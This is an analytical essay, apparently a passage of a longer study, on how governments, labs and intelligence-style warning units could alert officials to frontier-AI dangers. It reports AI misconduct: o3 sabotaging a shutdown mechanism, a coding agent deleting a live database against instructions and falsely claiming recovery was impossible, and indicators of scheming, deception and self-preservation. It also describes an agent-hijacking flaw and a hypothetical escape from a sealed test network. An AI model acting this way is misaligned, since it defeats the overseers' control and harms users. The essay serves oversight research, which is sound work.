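Article 90 of the AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or is powerful enough to belong in the systemic-risk class. The second ground concerns the model's classification and is not a warning.

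The Act does not define "concrete identifiable risk". A general fear that models are getting better at hacking would presumably fail the test. A suspicion that Model K will help criminals shut down hospitals in several member states would probably pass, since it specifies the model, the harm and how the model would contribute to it. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, an alert must contain a point of contact at the lab, the facts and the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant. The panel does not have to state how likely the danger is, what anyone should do about it or by when.

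The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. The Commission says most are academics, and none may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how they raise an alert. Any member can start preparing one without waiting for a request, but sending it takes a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes if every seat is filled. The reason given in the preamble for requiring a majority is the possible consequences for the company concerned.

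The EU therefore now requires less evidence for a warning but agreement from more people. By contrast, the American directive of 1979 let an intelligence agency skip consultation when a warning could not wait. The panel's rules must provide for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object. If the panel can use this procedure for alerts, it may be able to get the 31 votes in days, without a meeting. An expert who loses the vote may still speak in public, but not about anything confidential.

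Panel members may find it harder to get evidence than to get votes. They work outside the labs, so they see what the labs publish and what the AI Office shows them. To obtain more, the member in charge of a task needs the backing of a third of the panel and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. The Office has two weeks to approve or refuse the request.

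Once the Office receives a complete alert, it has another two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks for more information during that time, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. Even if the panel had voted on Model K on 9 March, the day of the test, the Office could have taken until 23 March to decide. That is a week before the release, but a week after the hospitals had to start closing the weaknesses.

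The Office's powers are much stronger than those of the American states. It can demand documents from the lab, evaluate the model and, through the Commission, ask the lab to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An alert is enough for the Office to request documents or evaluate the model, but the Commission can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". These powers apply only to the lab, so the Office cannot use them to tell a hospital to repair its network, although that may be the quickest way to prevent the harm.

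There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the meeting on 23 November 2026, mentions none. This is weak evidence, because the regulation does not list qualified alerts among the things the panel's secretariat must publish. The same account shows that the panel has influence without a vote, because its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

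### Voluntary channels in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that set up two federal channels. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the first, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to take part. The clearinghouse is meant to stop members duplicating each other's searches for flaws, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which ones need patches first.

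A report to this channel requires only a flaw that someone can verify, even if it has caused no harm and there is no forecast that it will. The channel would suit part of the letter about Model K, because the testers could submit the weaknesses that the model exploited and the clearinghouse could get patches to hospitals. But it covers flaws in software rather than dangers from models, so it has no obvious place for a warning that a lab is about to release a model that can exploit such flaws by itself.

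The second channel concerns the models. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework through which a lab can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The lab can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. In effect, the tests set an alert threshold that the public does not know. If a lab took part, federal testers could find the danger themselves while there was still time to act.

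The order does not specify what officials should do if they find one, and it cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence or approval for new models. In August, however, ARI described the administration as regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, the strongest American response to a warning, blocking a release, has no published rules, and a tester with worrying results cannot know what evidence would be enough to trigger it.

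### Alert thresholds inside the labs

Many of the earliest signs of danger appear in a lab's own tests. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. At one such level, a model could give serious help to someone planning a major cyberattack. Safeguards take time to build, so the company runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold below the critical level. A model that crosses the threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

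The reasoning comes down to a subtraction:

> alert threshold = critical level − largest gain expected before the next test

Suppose that a lab sets the critical level at five successful network takeovers in ten runs and expects models to gain at most two between rounds, so it sets the alert threshold at three. (These numbers are invented, and Google's framework does not use this formula.) Model K, with four takeovers, sets off the alert without reaching the critical level, which gives the lab some time to prepare. But Model K improved on the previous best by four, twice the expected gain. If the earlier model had managed two takeovers instead of none, the same gain would have taken Model K past the alert threshold and the critical level in one round, with no early warning. The method therefore depends on the lab's estimate of how fast its models will improve. The first version of Google's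 framework tried to limit the gap between rounds by aiming to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training.

These thresholds have worked as intended at least once. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google thought a revised version might reach that level within months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards.

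Google can raise this kind of alert before any harm has occurred and without certainty, but the alert goes to people inside the company. Sharing information with governments comes after this early warning. In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google says it aims to do so once a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

State law does little to close the gap. California already requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and New York will too. Neither state requires a lab to tell anyone when a model still in development crosses a threshold. ARI's blueprint would require each lab to specify the point at which it notifies federal authorities.

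### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a public warning. Six senior officials, two of them American, signed the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for and to transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

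This is a strategic warning, addressed to boards and executives. The officials told them to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. No law specified when the agencies should issue the warning or what proof they needed. They also gave readers little means of checking their judgement. CyberScoop noted that the statement cites no secret sources or methods for its conclusion. The statement also contains no probabilities and names no model.

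The officials conceded that their advice was not new. A company that follows it by updating its software faster therefore loses little if the warning turns out to be wrong, but an executive who has ignored the same advice for years has no new reason to follow it now. Grabo's test was whether the decision-maker has been warned and knows it. A statement to every business leader in five countries cannot meet that test, because nobody has to reply and the agencies cannot tell from the statement alone which hospitals have acted.

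## The case for a separate warning function

All of these channels depend on someone having already noticed a danger, usually while doing other work. Advocates of a separate warning function, most of whom come from American intelligence, think that noticing danger is a job in itself. They argue that the habits that make people good at reporting events or forecasting the most likely outcome can also make them overlook the evidence that matters for a warning.

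### Grabo on what warning is not

*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a condensed edition of a classified textbook Grabo wrote in the early 1970s, gives the fullest version of the argument. Grabo distinguishes warning from current intelligence because the analysts who follow events every day are busiest when warning matters most. She expected the distinction to surprise many readers, since these analysts seem best placed to see trouble coming. But in a crisis, the number of items they ought to deal with can easily rise tenfold and they have to give more briefings, so they have no time to go back to a half-forgotten report from two months ago.

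Daily reports also leave out much of what a warning analyst needs. Their writers have good reasons to drop an item that is tenuous, contradicts another, arrived months late or makes a dull story. New signs may become scarce in the last week or two before an attack, when the visible preparations are complete. The daily report then contains little new, and its readers may conclude that the danger is fading when it is as great as ever.

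Suppose that in January a tester saw an earlier version of the invented Model K trying passwords on a machine outside the exercise. The tester's note blamed a badly configured network, and no tracker listed the episode because it caused no harm. In March, Model K completes four takeovers, and everyone writes about that number. Only someone who had kept the January note and had time to reread it would ask whether Model K will stay inside the network it is given.

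Grabo also denied that warning comes from compiling facts. She compared a list of indications to the testimony in a trial, where a jury may hear a lot of evidence and still acquit because the witnesses disagree or the defendant has never done such a thing before. She called warning "an intangible, an abstraction, a theory, a deduction, a perception, a belief". Somebody has to form that belief and argue for it, however long the list of incidents is.

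Her most contentious claim is that warning does not come from a majority of analysts. She wrote that in crisis after crisis, a minority had come closest to the truth. Its members were usually scattered across the agencies, so the customary footnote recording one agency's dissent did not capture their view. Bringing more people into the process tended to weaken the judgement for the sake of unanimity.

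This evidence is weaker than it looks, because somebody in a large intelligence service is usually predicting an attack. After an attack, investigators find the person who predicted it, but they have no reason to look for colleagues who made similar predictions in years when nothing happened. Judging how much weight a dissenter deserves would require counting those failed predictions too. Grabo's practical demand was only that experienced dissenters get a proper hearing.

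Grabo thought the best reason to have separate warning analysts was that they could spend all their time on in-depth research. But in her 1987 monograph she called it a mistake to leave warning to a few specialists, because an expert on some obscure subject may be the first to see that something is wrong. Her doctrine therefore supports a warning unit that works alongside analysts in every other office who stay alert.

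### A unit that can skip coordination

In *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), Gentry and Gordon proposed an office that would put much of this doctrine into practice. Both had worked in intelligence and had taught a course on warning together at the US National Intelligence University. An estimate can give a judgement without recommending action, but a warning, in the definition that Gilmour quotes, tells senior decision-makers about a possible or impending event and recommends that they consider acting.

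*Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?* is a review of Gentry and Gordon's book by Manosevitz, who had been an intelligence officer for 15 years. By his account, Gentry and Gordon think American warning has deteriorated because the agencies abolished key posts, cut back specialised training and overemphasised current analysis. They reject the doctrine that every analyst is a warning analyst, because they think ordinary analysts are incapable of the work and their managers are unwilling to support it.

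Gentry and Gordon would give the job of warning to a small unit of senior analysts and let it bypass coordination, in which other offices comment on a text and agree to it before it goes out. Grabo had seen colleagues and editors qualify warnings during coordination until readers could no longer tell what the analyst believed. The 1979 directive waived consultation only for urgent warnings, whereas Gentry and Gordon would always exempt their unit. An equivalent unit in the EU could alert the AI Office without first getting a majority of a panel of 60 scientists to agree.

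The CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) discusses a collection of case studies that often recommend dedicated warning products over warnings placed inside standard reports. This supports creating a separate warning product, which existing analysts could write, but does not show that a separate staff is needed.

### Proctor's warning mindset

Proctor, who worked for the intelligence directorate of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to define warning by studying how people in the field describe it. He used grounded theory, in which a researcher labels passages of text with short codes, groups the codes into categories and builds a theory from those categories. He first coded existing documents on warning, then his consultations with experts.

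He arrived at seven principles. Warning counteracts surprise and requires its own mindset. It must give decision-makers time to decide and act. It involves identifying threats, sorting them by urgency and tracking them. A warning is an explicit communication that seeks to persuade, and it depends on the relationship between intelligence officers and policymakers.

Proctor then divided the work into four functions. *Exploratory warning* surveys the whole range of threats so that officials can plan and allocate resources. *Transition warning* monitors a particular threat to identify when officials should put a plan into effect. *Dynamic warning* supports quick decisions during a crisis, and *explicit warning* means telling the person with the authority to respond. A safety institute that asked whether AI agents might start working together against their operators would be doing exploratory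 warning. Testing every new model for signs of this would be transition warning, though most people would call it tracking.

Proctor's mission includes some of the work of trackers and estimators, and he requires an agency or a whole intelligence community to perform all four functions. That requirement alone does not settle whether one unit should perform them all.

He does sharply separate the two mindsets. Warning analysts should put "possibilities over probabilities", while traditional analysts look for the most likely explanation and maintain it as their agency's line. If an AI agent reached the internet from a test environment meant to be sealed, a traditional analyst might decide that someone had probably misconfigured the network and stop investigating. A warning analyst could agree but still ask what else would be in the logs if the agent had been looking for a way out.

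Grabo insisted that warning is an assessment of probabilities. This conflicts with exploring possibilities only if the warning analyst never returns to the question of how likely the danger is. She also pointed out that several surprise attacks had been quite likely all along, though analysts had not known it. Exploring a possibility is one way to discover that analysts have misjudged its probability.

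Proctor would replace the labels "strategic" and "tactical" with a definition of warning in three senses, as a mission, a communication and a mindset. His study is good evidence of how specialists understand their work, but it gives little support to the claim that a separate function catches more dangers, because he did not set out to compare agencies with and without one. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023), an earlier paper from the same research, already treated warning as a distinct discipline.

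### Seven indicators and a scale for AI

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* for warning about a technology early, because officials may be unable to shape its uses once it has spread. The most developed attempt at early warning for AI is the scheme that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published in February 2026. It applies the method of indicators and indications to loss of control, a state in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the result. IST drew on four closed meetings with labs and researchers, follow-up interviews and two crisis exercises. It argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough for governments to treat the risk as a priority, which is similar to Grabo's reasoning about Pearl Harbor.

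The scheme has seven indicators:

| Indicator | What the AI system does | What a monitor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals covertly while appearing to obey | Missing reasoning steps or invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible the target is |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs through lies or omissions | Different answers under test and in real use |
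| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A disabled shutdown script |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or data it was not given | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend | Good results in training, harmful ones in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned with its developers' aims | Unlogged changes to the model |

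In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, the scheme's developers say they expect a list like this to help because they think people will lose control of AI in steps. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their wishes, while appearing normal most of the time. Companies often dismiss the early steps as glitches.

Some of the indicators are too broad to distinguish a dangerous future from an ordinary one. One indication of goal misgeneralisation that IST cites is a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-written files. Insecure code is a real problem, but it would exist even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system, so it is a poor sign of loss of control. IST also cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, which is much closer to loss of control.

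IST turns the indications into a level:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across real uses, two or more indicators together, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
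| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

Two analysts could apply IST's criteria to the same facts and give very different warnings. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database against instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its user that the data could not be restored. IST found three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident, it belongs at Level 2. But it also involved concealment and measurable harm, and IST does not make clear whether a case must meet all the criteria for Level 4 or only some of them.

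The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has also been slow to assign a level on its scale. In February it declined to name a current level, although it had already documented incidents in real use, which ruled out Levels 0 and 1 by its own definitions. In August it put the summer's incidents at Level 2. IST concedes that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at the most serious levels people may have too little time to contain them. Any useful warning would therefore have to come at Level 2 or 3, and the definitions of those levels depend on judgements about terms such as "isolated" and "consistent".

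### Easterly's weekly council

IST's scheme provides a vocabulary and a threshold but doesn't create an office that has to use them. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed one in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026). The government would convene technical leaders from the American labs and its own top intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including what the intelligence agencies know about foreign models.

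Easterly would have them ask, "What is the most dangerous plausible story these signals could be telling us?" They would then consider what to do now if that story were true. This would make Proctor's mindset part of the agenda. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against them, the main gaps in knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president.

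Easterly's proposal would give warnings a named recipient who has to decide what happens next, which most channels in 2026 lack. The council would meet weekly, like the old Watch Committee, but that committee had a full-time staff and Easterly mentions none. Lab executives and agency heads have little time to reread old test logs. Without analysts to do that between meetings, the council would see only what its members brought, and the labs would have commercial reasons to bring less.

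Easterly says the council would need no new agency or law. According to NDU Press (2017), the book *Warnings* ended with an earlier, more ambitious proposal for a new national warning body.

### The argument step by step

Put together, these writers' case for a separate staff to warn about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Some dangers from frontier AI are so grave that officials should hear about them while they are still unlikely. (Value judgement)
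2. Early signs of these dangers usually exist, scattered across test logs, incident reports and old notes. (Empirical)
3. People who also have to track and estimate will miss many of the signs, because daily work takes their time and their training directs them to the likeliest explanation. (Empirical)
4. Normal review delays or softens the warnings they do write. (Empirical)
5. A small staff with no other duties and direct access to a decision-maker would get more real dangers to that person in time. (Empirical)
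6. The extra warnings would be worth the staff's cost and its false alarms. (Partly empirical, partly a value judgement)

Therefore, organisations that monitor frontier AI should give warning to a separate staff.

Few people would reject the opening value judgement outright. IST's cases are fair evidence that signs of loss of control appear before any catastrophe, although nobody yet knows which signs lead to one. The claim that daily work crowds out warning rests mainly on the testimony of Grabo, Gentry and Gordon, who knew the work well but had also made warning their specialty. A safety institute could easily test this claim by giving two teams the same six months of old logs, requiring only one to write daily reports, and comparing how many known problems each found.

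The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a separate staff would do better. Separation gives analysts time, but it does not guarantee that they will use it well or that anyone will listen. The American Strategic Warning Staff worked only on warning, and in 1980 its own Director thought it was floundering.

### Groupthink and cherry-picking

Manosevitz objects that Gentry and Gordon do not address how a small exempt unit could go wrong. Its members might fall into groupthink, give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, or pick out only the alarming items. These risks are serious for people whose job is to find threats, and the exemption from coordination removes the colleagues most likely to catch their mistakes.

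The remedy is for the unit to consult the trackers and estimators without needing their consent. Before sending a warning, the unit could show it to them and give them a few hours to reply. They could attach objections, but they could not edit the warning or hold it back. The official would then see the evidence on both sides, as in Easterly's assessments, and the unit could still warn quickly. When minutes matter, the unit could send the warning first and the objections later.

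Richard Clarke, a co-author of *Warnings*, offers a similar test of a warner's credibility. According to MIT News, he says that people with a real warning give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. This works for data, since a colleague can show that a log is incomplete or that an evaluation was badly designed. It works less well for the forecast itself because, as Grabo pointed out, nobody can confirm or refute a warning until it is too late.

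Manosevitz also favors forecasters' methods and faults Gentry and Gordon for dismissing prediction markets, arguing that analysts cannot improve their accuracy without keeping track of their predictions. A warning unit should record a probability with each warning, but it would take years to learn much about how accurate those probabilities were. If the unit issued ten warnings a year at 5% each, it should expect one to come true about every two years, or every ten years if the real probability was only 1%. Several years without an event would be consistent with either figure. Successful warnings would make the record even harder to interpret, because they would prevent the events they described.

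Groupthink is harder to fix, but large organisations suffer from it too. Grabo's complaint about consensus was that whole agencies talk themselves into the same mistake. A second group with different habits reduces the chance that everyone misses a danger, provided that it does not absorb the first group's assumptions. Rotating its members is one way to prevent that. The Strategist's *Australia needs a national centre for strategic warning intelligence* proposes a deliberately small centre staffed by people on loan from several agencies. For AI, these could be testers, network defenders and forecasters. The drawback is that an analyst who leaves after a year may be the only person who remembers an earlier strange result.

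## The case for leaving warning to those who track and estimate

A warning unit with rotating members has to keep relearning what the people who run the tests already know. Many intelligence officers would therefore leave warning to the analysts who follow each subject every day and write the estimates on it. They think warning of bad news is part of a good analyst's job, and they expect a separate office to know less and hear about a danger later.

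### Every analyst a warning analyst

The CIA turned this view into its doctrine that every analyst is a warning analyst. The preface to Davis (2003), a paper on strategic warning from the agency's Sherman Kent Center, cites the doctrine along with CIA guidance that "sound analytic tradecraft is the best assurance of good warning analysis". Tradecraft means an analyst's ordinary methods, such as checking sources, testing assumptions and stating how sure one is. An analyst who does these things well should not need a separate method for warning of dangers.

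Analysts who follow a subject every day may be the first to notice a change. Davis imagined a pro-American government that analysts consider safe because its security forces are loyal. The first signs that the analysts are wrong might appear in church sermons, in informal newsletters, or in the price and quality of rice, which affect the mood of junior officers' families. Someone who has followed the country for years might know to watch the rice, but a warning analyst responsible for the whole world probably would not. Davis also pointed out that analysts in regular units already have databases, expert colleagues and contacts among policymakers, which a new office would have to borrow or build.

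A separate warning unit also adds a handover where information can get lost. Suppose all four takeovers by the invented Model K began with the same badly configured print server. The tester who watched the runs knows this, but a warning analyst who reads only the tracker entry sees "4 of 10 runs". The letter to the National Cyber Director needs the missing detail so that hospitals know what to fix.

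This kind of detail seems to matter. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviewed a collection of 16 case studies and found that they generally supported intelligence scholar Erik Dahl's argument that leaders prevent attacks when they receive detailed tactical warnings and are willing to listen. General warnings can also help. In one case, a broad warning about foreign takeovers led to a law that a government later used to block a company's sale to a firm with Russian connections.

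### Why intelligence leaders gave up the warning post

The post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning was abolished in 2011. Weinbaum and colleagues quote no official explanation, but they set out the arguments against centralising warning. A single office depends heavily on the personality of whoever runs it. It also isolates warning from the regional and technical analysts who should be doing it every day, so warning is easily overlooked.

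The history of the post gave its critics some support. It had existed for more than 13 years when the DCI Task Force (1992), which Robert Gates had set up to examine warning, reported that the agencies had ample data but had yet to solve the "warning problem". The task force thought that warning should be the agencies' first priority, found that it wasn't, and treated the detailed structure of the warning system as secondary. Supporters of the post could answer that, by the task force's own account, nobody had ever made a major effort to warn about the full range of threats beyond a Warsaw Pact attack. But a new unit will suffer as much as the old post did if leaders give warning a low priority.

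*The Tradecraft of Warning* (Pherson, 2021) describes a similar closure. Pherson had run a department that watched 26 countries for political instability and, by his account, never made a wrong call. The people it served decided they did not need a separate warning department. Pherson strongly disagreed, arguing that ordinary analysts build a model of how something works and often ignore whatever doesn't fit, while warning analysts look for the information that doesn't fit.

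A department could avoid ever missing a call by warning about all 26 countries every month, so a record of no misses is not strong evidence that it warns well. Pherson's remedies also suit ordinary analysts, who can list the assumptions behind a judgement at the start and check them again at the end, or look for possible mistakes in the judgement before they publish it.

A staff whose only task is to warn may also feel obliged to keep issuing warnings. Davis reported that a senior policymaker was indignant at what he saw as a bureaucratic need to warn to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

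### Davis's version

Jack Davis, who had worked for the CIA since 1956, first as an employee and then as a contractor, made the most careful case for this position. He divided strategic warning into two kinds of work, both of which analysts already did. In the first, which is ordinary estimating, analysts think a danger is likely and have to convince officials who have overlooked it. In the second, they think a danger is unlikely, or cannot tell, but the harm would be so great that officials should consider preparing anyway. The CIA had a set of techniques for the second kind, called alternative analysis, which included arguing against the agreed view and working through "what if" questions.

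Davis blamed some famous failures on too much faith in prediction. In September 1962, for example, the agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. He wanted analysts to choose topics by how much damage a danger could do, and thought limiting the damage mattered more than predicting accurately. This answers much of the complaint that ordinary analysts care only about the likeliest outcome, provided they also work on limiting damage from less likely dangers.

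In an earlier paper, Davis described a method for doing so. For a year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and rarely examined that assumption. (The warning officer at the time, Charles Allen, did warn of an attack.) Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1993 to 1995, responded by promoting what became known as linchpin analysis. Analysts using it name the assumptions a judgement depends on, the events that could prove them wrong, and the early signs that the judgement needs revising.

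For Model K, an estimator using this method would start from the estimate that an attack on a hospital is unlikely. One linchpin might be the assumption that criminals cannot get past the lab's safeguards. The estimate would no longer hold if someone stole the model or published a way round the safeguards, and an early sign would be criminals offering access to an unrestricted copy. The estimator's explanation of why the danger is unlikely would therefore also provide a list of things to watch for.

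The CIA's experience suggests that teaching the method is easier than getting people to use it. In May 1998, India's new government surprised American intelligence by testing nuclear weapons, as it had promised to do during its election campaign. Two reviews found that analysts and managers were still paying too little attention to their assumptions. The CIA's inspector general partly blamed pressure on analysts to be fast, brief and decisive. Those pressures come from daily reporting, so the case supports the advocates of a separate staff more than it supports Davis.

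Davis wanted regular units to do most of the extra warning work because he preferred to increase the number and skill of analysts rather than "the complexity of the table of organization". But he acknowledged that daily demands could crowd out deeper research, and he told leaders to prevent it. He also wanted a warning officer to issue independent warnings and temporarily take in analysts whose work contradicted their colleagues'. He thought the claim that every analyst is a warning officer was probably true "if intent rather than effect is the standard".

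Even the 1979 option of giving strategic warning no special attention would have kept some specialists. According to the CIA, it would have abolished the Strategic Warning Staff but left the warning officer with an office of seven people, including himself.

Manosevitz also questioned whom a separate unit would serve. Gentry and Gordon define strategic warning as serving senior leaders, but Manosevitz thinks mid-level officials need it at least as much, since they often bring decisions to their superiors. He believes officials care more about whether an analysis helps them decide than about what it is called. This favours the regular analysts, who already deal with mid-level officials. He also criticised Gentry and Gordon for quickly dismissing cyber threats as a topic for strategic warning, an objection that applies directly to AI. They had argued that such threats are hard to capture in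 lists of indicators, which he took as a reason to develop new methods.

### The forecaster's argument

Forecasters have a different reason for doubting that warning needs its own staff. They think an estimate already contains the warning if it includes a good probability and the severity of the event. Suppose a break-in at a company would cost $2 million and a hospital shutdown $100 million (both figures are invented). The estimator put the chance of a break-in at about 65% and of a hospital shutdown at 5%.

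> expected cost = probability × cost if the event happens

The expected cost is $1.3 million for the break-in and $5 million for the hospital attack, so the hospital attack ranks first even though it is far less likely. The estimator would still have to name an official, an action and a deadline, but that would take an afternoon and wouldn't require a new department. However, the calculation needs reliable inputs. An estimator can look up past attacks on hospitals, but would have to guess both the probability and the cost of people losing control of an AI system altogether.

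The forecaster also argues, as Manosevitz did against Gentry and Gordon, that nobody can learn whether warnings are any good without scoring them. Gentry and Gordon dismissed the research of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of forecasts. Davis noted in 2002 that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings. Without one, neither a warning unit nor the ordinary analysts can show that they warn better.

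Tetlock's best-known evidence comes from a tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams of researchers recruited people to forecast world events. Over the four years, IARPA asked nearly 500 questions, typically about whether something would happen by a given date. The standard measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

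> score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who says 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won, and it also ran experiments on its own forecasters. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. This is encouraging for organizations that would rather train their existing staff than hire new people.

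The tournament measured how accurately people answer questions that others have chosen. It did not test whether they would notice a danger nobody had asked about, or whether an official would have acted on their answers. In a 2020 essay, *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed looking for unnamed dangers by imagining a range of futures and breaking each into smaller questions that forecasters can answer soon. This would help, but someone would still have to imagine a future that includes the danger.

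The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to take care over small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the error adds (*q* − *p*)² to the average penalty. Saying 1% when the truth is 5% therefore adds 0.0016, the same as saying 54% when the truth is 50%, even though the first error understates a danger fivefold and the second hardly matters. A logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely, and would make the penalty for the first error about 13 times that for the second. Anyone using scored forecasts for warning should therefore use a logarithmic score.

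Tetlock's results also cast some doubt on the claim that subject experts see change first, because many of his best forecasters were volunteers with no special knowledge of the subjects. On AI, however, the experts have done better. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked the best general forecasters and AI experts whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The general forecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. On the Institute's four questions of this kind about AI progress, the general forecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

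Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, and a monitor that relied on their probabilities to decide when to warn would have warned late. But because the forecasters wrote down their numbers, researchers can measure the error, which they can't do for most warnings about AI.

### One staff for frontier models

The case for a single staff is stronger for AI than for most subjects that intelligence services cover, because few people can judge what a frontier model can do. Suppose a safety institute has 12 people who can test a model's hacking skills. If it moves three of them into a warning unit, it loses a quarter of its testing. It could instead fill the unit with people who cannot run the tests, but they would have to ask the testers what the results mean.

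Intelligence warning units could bring together reports from many agencies, but much of the best evidence about AI comes from tests that a handful of people designed and watched, like the ten runs behind all three texts about Model K. A warning unit could usefully compare those runs with incident reports and other labs' results, but so could an estimator.

Safety institutes already test models, publish results and raise alarms without a separate warning staff. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI told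 OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day. A separate warning unit would probably only have delayed the fix.

That warning was easy to give, though, because the testers could prove the flaws existed, and OpenAI wanted to fix them and could do so with little effort. The letter about Model K is a request for an official to consider delaying a lab's product because of a 5% chance of harm. An institute whose testers depend on labs for early access to models has a reason to hesitate before sending it. Separate staff in the same institute would feel some of that pressure, but they would not have to ask the lab for access to its next model themselves.

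### A duty that everyone has

The usual objection to the doctrine that everyone is a warning analyst is that it leaves no one accountable when analysts fail to warn. Proctor considered this problem for individuals and for whole offices, and reached a different conclusion for each.

Proctor partly agreed with the doctrine about individual analysts. Grabo, Gentry and Gordon all thought good warning analysts have special qualities, which for Grabo included initiative, hard work and a willingness to risk being wrong. Proctor answered that none of them had shown how these qualities differ from what any good analyst needs. He thought training could help people adopt the warning mindset, but he doubted that most analysts could switch into it whenever they needed to. People find it harder to challenge a view once they have formed it. The tester who in January blamed Model K's password attempts on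 a badly configured network is therefore a poor choice to decide in March whether that explanation was right.

Proctor rejected the doctrine as applied to offices. Customers constantly ask for current reports, managers often reward analysts for how much they publish, and every office needs a settled view to give its readers. Training individual analysts changes none of this. He thought a dedicated team would probably be better at considering unlikely possibilities but would face organisational problems of its own. Mixed arrangements would suffer from disputes over who was responsible for what, and would often need more authority and access to leaders than they could realistically get.

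Proctor therefore left several options open, including dedicated offices and specialists who help the wider workforce, as experts in analytic methods already do. In his view, an agency does not strictly need a warning office if its leaders decide who is responsible for each part of the work.

A safety institute could apply this by naming one tester for each model who must decide, within two days of every test, whether anyone outside needs a warning. The tester would record the decision, the reason and a probability. If a danger were missed, everyone would know who had made the judgement and why. Over time, the institute could also score the probabilities.

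The record could become a formality. Proctor made a similar criticism of required warning paragraphs in standard reports, which he thought usually protect the agency from blame rather than warn anyone. To prevent this, someone other than the tester would have to reread the cases in which the tester decided against a warning, and have the right to send one anyway. This is close to the role that Davis kept for the warning officer, and at a small institute it might take one person a day or two a week.

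## The case that the weak point is the response

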